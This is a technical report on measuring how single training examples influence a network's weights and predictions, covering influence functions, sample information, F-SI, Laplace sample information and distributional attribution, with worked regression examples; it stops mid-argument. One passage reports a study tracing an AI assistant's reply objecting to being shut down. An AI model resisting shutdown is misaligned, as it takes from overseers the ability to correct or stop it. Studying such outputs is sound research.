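# How training examples change a neural network's weights and its predictions: two measures of influence and the Fisher information that links them

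## What it means for a training example to influence a model

The influence of a training example is the difference that including it in the training data makes to the trained model. It depends on the rest of the data as much as on the example. A photograph of a dog has little influence in a dataset with thousands of similar photographs, but may have a lot if no other photograph shows a dog. Statisticians began to measure the influence of single data points on regression fits in the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted the statisticians' technique to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), and much of the research on "data attribution" has built on their work.

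"Influence" can refer to several quantities. In *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) distinguished the information that an example gives to a network's weights from the information that it gives to the network's predictions, and found that the two behave differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training documents on seven fine-tuned language models. Scores based on different sources of information, such as gradients and word overlap, ranked the same documents quite differently.

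### Weights, outputs and loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which form a vector $w$ with $d$ entries, where $d$ may be in the billions. For an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, the network computes an output $f_w(x)$, a vector of $k$ numbers that might be one score for each possible label. A training example $z_i$ pairs an input $x_i$ with the output $y_i$ that the network should produce, and a loss $L_i(w)$ measures how far the network's actual output is from $y_i$. Harutyunyan and colleagues use half the squared distance between $f_w(x_i)$ and $y_i$.

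Training starts from some initial weights and changes them in small steps so as to lower the mean loss over all $n$ examples,

$$R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(w).$$

Each training step moves the weights in the direction opposite the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trained network runs without the dataset, so a training example can affect a later prediction only through the weights it helped to set.

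The rest of this report uses two matrices of derivatives. The Jacobian $J(x)$ holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta w$, the output at $x$ changes by about $J(x)\,\Delta w$. The Hessian $H$ is a $d \times d$ matrix that holds the second derivatives of the mean training loss with respect to the weights. It describes the curvature of the loss. The higher the curvature in a direction, the more steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their minimum in that direction.

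### The leave-one-out change

Koh and Liang state the problem as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions differ without this training point? The direct way to find out is to train twice, once on the full dataset and once in the same way on the dataset without example $i$. The difference between the two resulting models is the leave-one-out change. For the weights it is

$$\Delta w = w_{-i} - w,$$

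where $w$ denotes the weights from the full dataset and $w_{-i}$ the weights from the reduced one.

Training usually involves chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can end with different weights. Comparing one run with an example to one run without it may therefore confuse the effect of the example with the effect of chance. One remedy is to fix the random seed, which makes training deterministic. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead defines influence as a difference between two probabilities, each taken over the randomness of training. Feldman and Zhang estimated that measuring this influence with a standard deviation below 0.1 for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take millions of training runs, so they measured a related quantity. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each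 on a random 70% of the examples, and for every example compared the networks trained on it with those that were not.

Removing a single example can also miss the effect of a group. If a dataset contains two copies of the same image, removing either one changes the model very little because the other remains, but removing both might change it a great deal. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem and sensitivity to chance as two of the reasons for growing doubts about the leave-one-out change as a target. Most of the theory is still meant to estimate that change.

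### The influence function

Retraining once per example is out of the question for a large network, but calculus gives an approximation that needs no retraining. The idea is to vary the emphasis on example $i$ continuously. Let $w(\epsilon)$ be the weights that minimise

$$R(w) + \epsilon L_i(w).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ these are the ordinary trained weights. At $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's share of the mean, which amounts to deleting it. (The remaining sum is still divided by $n$ and not by $n-1$, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.)

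At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(w(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L_i(w(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{dw}{d\epsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{dw}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $g_i = \nabla L_i(w)$ is the example's own gradient at the trained weights. This derivative is the influence function for the weights. Deletion corresponds to a step of $-1/n$ in $\epsilon$, and so

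$$\Delta w \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i .$$

If the network already fits an example perfectly, that example's gradient is zero, and the formula predicts that removing it won't change the weights. A large gradient offsets the gradients of the other examples, so removing the example moves the weights in a direction that increases its loss. The inverse Hessian makes this movement larger in directions where the training loss is flat; Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Harutyunyan and colleagues write the total loss as a sum instead of a mean, which makes the Hessian $n$ times larger, so their formula doesn't need the factor $1/n$.

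A model with one weight gives an easy test of the approximation. Suppose the model predicts the same number $w$ for every input, the loss is half the squared error, and the training values are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10. The best $w$ is their mean, 5. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the last example is $5 - 10 = -5$, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes $w$ by $-1$. The mean of the other four values is 3.75, so the actual change is $-1.25$. For this model, the formula divides by $n$ while the exact answer divides by $n-1$, so the discrepancy shrinks as the dataset grows.

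The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Both assumptions commonly fail for neural networks. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse, or may have one for which the derivation does not hold. Practitioners usually add a small positive constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, or of an approximation to it that has no downward-curving directions. The accuracy of the resulting influence estimate varies with the network and how it was trained.

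A list of changes to millions of weights is not much use to someone who wants to know why a model made a particular error. Koh and Liang therefore project the weight change onto the gradient of the loss at one test example:

$$L_{\text{test}}(w_{-i}) - L_{\text{test}}(w) \;\approx\; \nabla L_{\text{test}}(w)^\top \Delta w \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}(w)^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

The result is a single number, the estimated rise in the test loss if example $i$ were absent. It is positive when the example is helpful and negative when it is harmful. Koh and Liang's published score has the opposite sign because it is the derivative of the test loss as an example is given *more* emphasis. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), uses the same convention as Koh and Liang, so a positive score there means harm. Ranking examples by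 the absolute value of the score identifies those with the largest estimated effect, whether helpful or harmful.

The inverse Hessian in this formula affects which training examples count as helpful and which as harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then scored how much each training image helped or harmed its prediction on a test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images is never negative either. When they included it, many of the training 7s were scored as harmful.

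### Why researchers want to measure influence

The most common reason to measure influence is to explain a model's outputs. In one test, Koh and Liang trained a classifier on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital. They had removed most of the children from the training set, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. The influence scores for one misclassified child did reveal it, because each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

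Researchers often want to know whether a language model's output repeats training text or draws on something more abstract. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the highest-scoring training passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the highest-scoring passages shared a theme with the reply, and the top one came from a novel in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extended the approach from whole outputs to the internal components that interpretability researchers study.

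Influence can also help find mislabelled data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random tenth of 4,147 training emails, some spam and some not, and ranked the emails by each one's estimated influence on its own loss. Checking them in that order uncovered the flipped labels sooner than checking at random or by highest training loss. Feldman and Zhang use a similar comparison to measure memorisation. They define how much a training algorithm memorises an example's label as the drop in the chance of predicting it correctly when the example is left out of training. They estimate that about 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, score 0.3 or more, where 1 would mean that the network always gets the label right with the example and never without it.

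Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, add governance and data provenance to the motives, but still consider the underlying problem open. Explanations based on influence scores also call for caution. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a given fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence scores could be used to find those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or construction.

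### Moved weights and moved predictions

Some of these uses concern one output and others concern the model as a whole, and a small model is enough to show that the answers can come apart. Suppose a landlord predicts monthly rent in euros from a flat's floor area and whether it has a sauna:

$$f_w(x) = w_1 \cdot \text{area} + w_2 \cdot \text{sauna},$$

where "sauna" is 1 or 0 and both weights start at zero. Exactly one flat in the training data has a sauna, and it costs 300 euros more than its area would suggest. Training sets $w_2$ to 300 and fits $w_1$ to the other flats. Without the sauna flat, $w_1$ comes out the same, and $w_2$ stays at zero because no remaining example produces a gradient for it.

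One measure of influence is how far the weights moved. Here the weight change is $\Delta w = (0, -300)$, a distance of 300. Calculating it involves only the flats in the training data.

One way to measure a training example's influence is by how far it moves a chosen prediction. Here, the predicted rent falls by 300 euros for a flat with a sauna and does not change for a flat without one. The Jacobian of this model is the row (area, sauna), and multiplying it by the weight change $\Delta w$ gives both results exactly because the model is linear in its weights. Koh and Liang's test-loss score is a measure of this kind, and it can be large for one test example and zero for another.

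To measure how far predictions move across many inputs, we must first choose an evaluation distribution, which specifies the inputs and how common each kind is. Suppose removing one training example changes the predicted rent by 300 euros for flats with a sauna and leaves other predictions unchanged. In a city where one flat in a hundred has a sauna, the squared change averages 900, and its square root gives a typical change of 30 euros. In a resort where every flat has one, the average is 90,000 and the typical change is 300 euros. We square the changes so that rises and falls don't cancel. From here on, "prediction change" means the squared leave-one-out change in a network's outputs, averaged over a stated evaluation distribution.

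### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Distances between weights and distances between outputs come in different units, and neither is yet an amount of information. Harutyunyan and colleagues express both through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

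The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average extra surprise of someone who expects outcomes to follow $q$ when they follow $p$. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ generally differs from $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

Deterministic training yields one definite weight vector and not a spread of them, and the KL divergence between two distinct points is infinite. Adding the same Gaussian noise to both points solves this. The comparison is then between two Gaussians with different means, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the noise spreads in each direction. Because the covariances match, the normalising constants cancel in the ratio $p/q$. Writing $x = m_1 + u$, where the noise $u$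 averages to zero, leaves

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = u^\top \Sigma^{-1}(m_1-m_2) + \tfrac12 (m_1-m_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(m_1-m_2).$$

The term in $u$ vanishes on averaging, and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\,(m_1-m_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(m_1-m_2).$$

This is half the squared distance between the means, with the distance in each direction measured relative to the noise in that direction. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change its value. Harutyunyan and colleagues apply the formula twice, first with the trained weights as the means and then with the network's outputs. For small changes, the Fisher information matrix links the two results. The choice of noise strongly affects the result. The two rent predictions for a flat with a sauna differ by 300 euros, which gives 4.5 nats if the noise has a standard deviation of 100 euros and 0.045 nats if it is 1,000 euros.

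## Two measures: information in the weights and information in the predictions

Harutyunyan and colleagues derive their measures for the weights and predictions in the same way. They start with a quantity from information theory that is impractical to compute, replace it with an upper bound that compares training with and without the example, and add Gaussian noise to keep the result finite.

### The unique information in one example

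Let $S$ be the full training set, $S_{-i}$ the same set without example $z_i$, and $p(w \mid S)$ the distribution of the final weights after training on $S$. Imagine an observer who knows the training algorithm and every example except $z_i$. The observer's best forecast of the weights is an average over all the examples that might fill the empty place:

$$r(w \mid S_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\,p(w \mid S_{-i}, z')\,\big].$$

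The unique information that $z_i$ gives to the weights is the KL divergence between the actual distribution and this forecast:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid S)\,\|\,r(w \mid S_{-i})\big).$$

Information theorists call this quantity the conditional pointwise mutual information. The information is called "unique" because the observer already knows the other examples. If $z_i$ resembles many of them, the forecast will usually be close to the truth without it, so $z_i$ adds little.

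Computing $r$ would mean retraining with many different replacements for $z_i$, and then repeating the whole exercise for every other example in the dataset.

### An upper bound from training with and without the example

The bound avoids the average over replacements. Take any distribution $q(w)$ that does not depend on $z_i$, and split the logarithm in the divergence:

$$\log\frac{p}{r} = \log\frac{p}{q} - \log\frac{r}{q}.$$

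Now average both sides, first over weights that follow $p$ and then over the possible values of $z_i$. Since $r$ is the average of $p$ over those values, the last term becomes $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$, which is never negative. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = \mathbb{E}_{z_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{z_i}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Harutyunyan and colleagues choose $q = p(w \mid S_{-i})$, the distribution of the weights after training without the example. They call the resulting divergence the sample information of $z_i$:

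$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid S)\,\|\,p(w \mid S_{-i})\big).$$

Feldman and Steinke used the same divergence in 2018 to define the stability of a training algorithm, but they averaged it over the examples in a dataset and took the worst case over all datasets. Sample information measures the effect of one example in a particular dataset.

The bound can be loose. Harutyunyan and colleagues computed both sides for one example in a toy dataset with two classes of 40 points in the plane. They fitted a linear regression by stochastic gradient descent, computing each training step from a random batch of five examples. The unique information was about 1.3 and the sample information about 3.0.

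The bound also holds only on average over the possible values of $z_i$. The 2021 paper states it for each individual example, but its proof takes this average. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, Harutyunyan's doctoral thesis (2023), states the averaged version. A single example can violate the bound. Suppose that adding $z_i$ leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, while most other possible examples would have shifted it. The sample information of $z_i$ is then zero, but its unique information is positive, because an observer who sees that the weights did not shift learns something about which example was there. Zero is arguably the better measure of influence here, since removing this example makes no difference to the model.

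### Why the divergence is infinite, and how noise makes it finite

With a fixed random seed, training on the same data always produces the same weights, so the sample information is infinite unless removing the example leaves the weights unchanged. An example that shifts one weight by a millionth therefore gets the same score as one that changes the whole model drastically.

Varying the seed does not generally make the divergence finite. From a fixed starting point, a finite dataset allows only finitely many batch orders, so training can end at only finitely many weight vectors. Training with the example will usually reach some vectors that training without it cannot, which makes the divergence infinite.

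Many theorists avoid the problem by assuming a different training algorithm, such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise at every step and so spreads the final weights over a continuous region. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that such algorithms do not match the performance of the ones that practitioners use. They leave training alone and add the noise once, after it has finished. If $A(S)$ denotes the weights that training produces, the smoothed weights are

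$$A_\Sigma(S) = A(S) + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the smoothing covariance. The smooth sample information (SI) is the divergence between the smoothed weights with and without the example. For deterministic training it compares two Gaussians with the same covariance, so

$$\mathrm{SI}_\Sigma(z_i) = \tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta w .$$

The noise is only part of the definition, so the network doesn't have to be run with noisy weights. On average, SI still bounds the unique information, but for an algorithm that trains as usual and then adds the noise.

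If the noise is the same in every direction, with variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\|\Delta w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Changing $\sigma$ rescales every score by the same factor, without changing the ranking of the examples. Giving some directions more noise than others can change the ranking, so choosing $\Sigma$ is part of defining the measure.

Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *Laplace Sample Information*, interpret sample information (SI) as a weight of evidence. Suppose someone sees the smoothed weights and has to decide whether the training set included $z_i$. When it did, SI is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the right answer. That ratio is typically about 1.6 when SI is 0.5 nats and about 150 when SI is 5 nats.

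Other measures in weight space do without the comparison between two trained models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores an example by how much its update brings the weights closer to where training eventually ends. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights before a step, $\theta^*$ the final weights, and $\Delta_k$ the part of the step due to example $k$. The score is

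$$2\,\Delta_k^\top(\theta^* - \theta_t) - \|\Delta_k\|^2 - \sum_{j \ne k} \Delta_k^\top \Delta_j ,$$

where $j$ runs over the other examples in the batch. Summed over the batch, these scores equal the fall in the squared distance to $\theta^*$. The second term lowers the score of an example with a very large update, such as a mislabelled one, whereas SI simply grows with the size of the change. The score also gives an example credit for movement that the rest of the data would have produced without it. SI gives no such credit, because it compares the final weights with those from training without the example.

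### Information in the predictions

For predictions, the observer sees the network's output $\hat y$ at a test input $x$ instead of its weights. The derivation runs as before. The unique information that $z_i$ gives to the prediction has an upper bound in the divergence between predictions after training with and without $z_i$. That divergence is also infinite when training and prediction are deterministic, and noise again makes it finite. This time the noise goes into the outputs, with variance $\sigma^2$ for each. Averaging over the evaluation distribution gives the functional sample information (F-SI):

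$$\text{F-SI}_\sigma(z_i) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(f_w(x), \sigma^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(f_{w_{-i}}(x), \sigma^2 I)\big) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f_w(x) - f_{w_{-i}}(x)\|^2 .$$

The last expression is the prediction change divided by $2\sigma^2$. It is exact for any deterministic training algorithm and any network, however large the change. Harutyunyan and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1 because it only rescales the scores. Ranking examples by F-SI therefore gives the same order as ranking them by prediction change, and the information theory adds only a unit and an interpretation.

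The formula contains no test labels, so a hospital could use scans from its current patients, before anyone had diagnosed them, to estimate F-SI and find which training records most affect its model's predictions. The sample of scans would need to represent the evaluation distribution. SI doesn't require such a sample because it compares the weights directly.

F-SI measures the evidence in a single noisy prediction. If the noise is independent across predictions, their evidence adds up. An example with an F-SI of 0.005 nats is almost undetectable from one prediction, but a thousand predictions provide about 5 nats on average.

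SI and F-SI are not on a common scale. F-SI can exceed SI because it computes predictions from the exact weights and then adds noise to them. Predictions computed from the smoothed weights could not contain more information about the training set than those weights do. Whether an example gives more information to the weights than to the predictions therefore depends on the noise chosen for each measure. Comparing how the two measures rank a set of examples avoids this problem.

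### A regression in which the rankings differ

The two rankings can disagree even in a regression with eleven training examples. The model is $f_w(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and gradient descent starts from zero weights and runs until it converges. Ten examples have the input $(1,0)$. Nine of these have the label 0, and one, example B, has the label 1. The eleventh, example A, has the input $(0,1)$ and the label 1.

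The inputs $(1,0)$ affect only $w_1$, and the squared loss is smallest when $w_1$ is the mean of their ten labels, 0.1. Example A alone determines $w_2$, which becomes 1. Training on all eleven examples therefore gives $w = (0.1, 1)$.

Without A, no example produces a gradient for $w_2$, so $w_2$ stays at 0. The weights are then $(0.1, 0)$, and the squared weight change is $1^2 = 1$. Without B, the nine remaining labels for the input $(1,0)$ are all 0, so $w_1$ is 0. The weights are then $(0, 1)$, and the squared weight change is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. With noise of variance 1 on each weight, SI is 0.5 nats for A and 0.005 nats for B, so A is a hundred times as informative as B by this measure.

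Removing A lowers the prediction for $(0,1)$ by 1 and leaves the prediction for $(1,0)$ as it was. Removing B lowers the prediction for $(1,0)$ by 0.1 and leaves the prediction for $(0,1)$ as it was. If a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs in the evaluation distribution are $(0,1)$ and the rest are $(1,0)$, the prediction changes are

$$\text{A: } \rho \cdot 1, \qquad \text{B: } (1-\rho)\cdot 0.01 .$$

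Suppose only one input in 10,000 is $(0,1)$ once the model is in use. The prediction change is then 0.0001 for A and about 0.01 for B, so B is about a hundred times as influential as A. If the evaluation distribution matches the training data, in which one input in eleven is $(0,1)$, the prediction changes are about 0.091 for A and 0.009 for B, so A is again more influential. The ranking flips when $\rho = 0.01(1-\rho)$, or one input in 101.

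| Example removed | Weights without it | Squared weight change | Prediction change if 1 input in 11 is (0,1) | Prediction change if 1 input in 10,000 is (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.091 | 0.0001 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 |
| One of the nine with label 0 | (0.111, 1) | 0.00012 | 0.00011 | 0.00012 |

The last row of the table shows the effect of removing one of the nine ordinary examples, which raises $w_1$ from 1/10 to 1/9, a squared change of about 0.00012. In the deployment with one $(0,1)$ input in 10,000, even an ordinary example affects the predictions slightly more than A does.

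The squared weight changes from removing each of those nine duplicates individually add up to about 0.001. But removing all nine at once would leave B as the only example with the input $(1,0)$ and raise $w_1$ to 1, a squared change of 0.81. Harutyunyan and colleagues likewise warn that the information in a large group is not the sum of the unique information of its members.

The result for A depends on where training starts. If $w_2$ had started at 1, it would have ended at 1 with or without A, and A's score would have been zero on both measures. If it had started at 5, it would have ended at 1 with A and at 5 without A, a squared weight change of 16. This dependence is reasonable because both measures describe what an example does within a particular training procedure, so neither score is a property of the example alone.

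The two kinds of change also differ in real training runs. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports small-scale pre-training experiments that measured the effect of a single example directly, by retraining. The change in the weights and the change in the model's behaviour differed by an order of magnitude. The size of this difference depends on how each change is scaled, and it does not show that the two measures would rank a large set of examples differently.

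### Prediction change and loss change

Most data attribution methods estimate the change in some number computed from the model, often its loss on one test example, rather than SI or F-SI. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, defines the leave-one-out effect as a signed difference in a "utility" at a single test input. Such a score describes the effect on one output, so a training example has a separate score for each test input.

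*Concept Influence* (2026) offers the loss summed over a test set as one possible target for attribution, which gives each training example a single score. Like F-SI, this score combines effects on many inputs, but it adds up signed changes in loss. If removing an example makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others, those changes cancel.

For the squared loss, simple algebra gives the exact relation between the two. Let $e = f_w(x) - y$ be the model's error on a test example before the removal, and $\delta = f_{w_{-i}}(x) - f_w(x)$ the resulting change in its prediction. The loss changes by

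$$\tfrac12\|e+\delta\|^2 - \tfrac12\|e\|^2 = e^\top\delta + \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 .$$

Averaged over the evaluation distribution, the second term on the right is F-SI with $\sigma = 1$. Hence

$$\text{average change in loss} = \mathbb{E}[e^\top \delta] + \text{F-SI}_1 .$$

The extra term is negative when the removal tends to move predictions towards the correct answers. If it is negative enough, it cancels F-SI completely.

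Example B can illustrate the cancellation. Suppose that the test set contains only the input $(1,0)$, for which the model predicts 0.1. Removing B lowers the prediction to 0. On a test example with the label 0, the loss falls from 0.005 to 0. On one with the label 1, it rises from 0.405 to 0.5. The effect of removing B on the average loss depends on how common the label 1 is among the test examples:

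- If none of them has the label 1, the average loss falls by 0.005, and B looks harmful.
- If 10% have the label 1, the average loss rises by 0.005, and B looks helpful.
- If 5% have the label 1, the average loss does not change, and B appears to have no influence.

F-SI is 0.005 in all three cases, because removing B moves every prediction by 0.1 whatever the labels are. The average change in loss is the right measure for deciding whether to delete B, because F-SI doesn't distinguish an example that improves the model from one that damages it. But the average change in loss can be zero even when removing an example changes the model's predictions.

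The influence-function score of Koh and Liang also differs from F-SI in being a first-order estimate. For the squared loss, it keeps only the term $e^\top\delta$, with $\delta$ itself estimated from the Jacobian. When the model fits a test example perfectly, $e$ is zero, so the score is zero however far the prediction would move. In the regression, the model correctly predicts 1 for $(0,1)$, so the score of A at that input is zero, even though removing A would change the prediction to 0.

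### Laplace Sample Information

Harutyunyan and colleagues choose the smoothing noise separately from the trained weights. Kaiser and colleagues proposed Laplace Sample Information (LSI), which instead obtains the spread of the weights from the curvature of the loss. LSI is based on the Bayesian idea of a posterior, a distribution that describes how uncertain the weights remain after training. The Laplace approximation replaces this posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance equal to the inverse of the Hessian of the total loss. The Gaussian is therefore narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

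LSI is the divergence between the approximate posteriors with and without the example. If their covariances are $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_{-i}$, and the network has $d$ weights, then

$$\mathrm{LSI}(z_i) = \tfrac12\Big[\Delta w^\top \Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\Delta w + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\Sigma\big) - d + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma_{-i}}{\det \Sigma}\Big].$$

The first term has the same form as SI, with $\Sigma_{-i}$ as the smoothing covariance. The remaining terms cancel if removing the example leaves the covariance unchanged. Otherwise they measure how much the example changes the uncertainty in the weights. SI leaves out this effect because it adds the same noise with and without the example.

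These terms matter for example A. Without A, the loss is flat in $w_2$, so the Hessian has no inverse and LSI is undefined. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss solves this. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained weights are about $(0.09, 0.5)$, and LSI is about 0.22 nats for A and 0.04 for B. Just over half of A's score comes from the shift in the weights. With $\lambda = 0.01$, A's score rises to about 1.8 nats, of which the shift contributes only 0.005. Almost all of the rest arises because, without A, only a weak penalty constrains $w_2$. An example can therefore have a large LSI mainly because the other data do not constrain one of the weights. The LSI formula does not include the evaluation distribution, so A ranks above B even if the model will almost never receive the input $(0,1)$.

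Computing LSI requires retraining the model without each example in turn. To reduce the computation, Kaiser and colleagues usually retrain only a small classifier that takes its inputs from a larger, frozen network, and keep only the diagonal of the Hessian. On 400 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, LSI scores from the small classifier and from a full convolutional network ranked the examples similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

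On a subset of 1,000 images, Kaiser and colleagues found only a weak correlation between LSI and the measure of Harutyunyan and colleagues. They attribute this to the linear approximation that the earlier method uses to avoid retraining. If they used F-SI, as the experiments in the 2021 paper do, the correlation may also be weak because F-SI measures information in the predictions, while LSI measures information in the weights.

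They also compared LSI with TRAK, a method that estimates the influence of each training example on each test prediction. They averaged each training example's TRAK scores over all the test examples. The rank correlation between these averages and LSI was 0.15, and the images with the highest and lowest averages looked much alike. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that TRAK fails as a measure of a training example's own importance. However, TRAK scores can be positive or negative, so the average can be close to zero even for an example that strongly affects many predictions. Averaging the squared scores would have been closer to F-SI and a fairer test of whether influence on predictions agrees with LSI.

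### Distributional data attribution

The posterior in LSI comes from the curvature around one trained network and does not describe how the weights vary across training runs with different seeds. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies that variation. It treats each training run as a draw from a distribution over trained models, and defines an example's influence as the change in this distribution when the example is left out of training.

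Let $\mu_S$ be the distribution of the final weights over random training runs, and let $m$ be any measurement of a trained model, such as its output at a given input. Write $m(\mu_S)$ for the resulting distribution of the measurement. The distributional influence of $z_i$ is

$$D\big(m(\mu_S),\, m(\mu_{S_{-i}})\big),$$

where $D$ is some way of comparing two distributions. It might be the difference between their means, the difference between their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the framework as deliberately general, and lists the KL divergence among the options.

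This framework includes both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' measures. If $m$ returns the weights and $D$ is the KL divergence, distributional influence is the sample information before smoothing. If $m$ returns the output at $x$, averaging the same divergence over $x$ gives the version for predictions. Using the Wasserstein distance as $D$ is another way to avoid infinite values when training is deterministic. Each distribution is then a single point, and the Wasserstein distance is the ordinary distance between the two points. This distance is finite without added noise, and it ranks examples exactly as SI does when the noise is equal in all directions.

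The choice of $D$ can change which example is most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks on a small synthetic regression problem and examined their predictions at one test input. One training example shifted the mean prediction the most, but another had the largest influence by Wasserstein distance. Removing this second example moved the mean modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found examples whose removal changes the variance of a measurement but barely affects its mean.

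The mean can hide such an effect. Suppose that every run predicts 0.5 when a certain example is in the training set, and that without it half the runs predict 0 and half predict 1. The mean prediction is 0.5 either way, so the example's influence on the mean is zero. F-SI detects the effect because it compares runs with the same seed, and for every seed, removing the example changes the prediction by 0.5, a squared change of 0.25.

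But fixing a seed can also make an example look influential when it is not. Removing an example may change every later batch, so that two runs with the same seed soon have little in common. If the two runs behave like independent draws from the same distribution, the squared difference between their predictions will average twice the variance of that distribution, even though removing the example has not changed the distribution. An estimate of F-SI from one pair of training runs would count all of this difference as information from the example.

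Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this reasoning to defend influence functions against evidence that they predict leave-one-out retraining poorly, and they call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, so detecting the change may take many runs. A method could estimate that change well even if its estimates correlate poorly with the outcome of a single retraining.

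## Why prediction change can be more informative, and the objections

Harutyunyan and colleagues say they used F-SI in their experiments because, for a linearised network, they can compute it without any computationally demanding operation on the weights. They do not claim that F-SI is always a better measure than SI. A linearised network replaces the real one with its first-order expansion around the initial weights.

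The argument for preferring prediction change has three premises: different weights can compute the same function, weight changes of the same size can affect predictions by different amounts, and people usually want to explain the model's behaviour. The third premise is the most open to dispute.

### Different weights can compute the same function

Take a small network with one input and two hidden units,

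$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(b_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(b_2 x),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the first unit have the weights $(a_1, b_1) = (1, 2)$ and the second $(a_2, b_2) = (3, 1)$. For positive $x$ the output is $2x + 3x = 5x$. Now swap the two units. All four weights change, and the squared weight change is 10, but the network adds the same two terms in the other order. With noise of variance 1 on each weight, SI is 5 nats. F-SI is zero on every evaluation distribution. A layer of just ten hidden units has 3,628,800 such orderings.

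Rescaling gives a second family of equivalent weights. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, so

$$a\,\mathrm{relu}(bx) = \frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{relu}(cb\,x).$$

The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ therefore compute the same function, although the squared distance between them is about 82. This distance grows without limit as $c$ increases.

One might object that removing a training example need not move the weights along these symmetries. For rescaling, the objection is partly right. In a network with a single unit and positive weights, the loss depends on the weights only through the product $ab$. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that product, the gradient is $gb$ for $a$ and $ga$ for $b$. With very small training steps,

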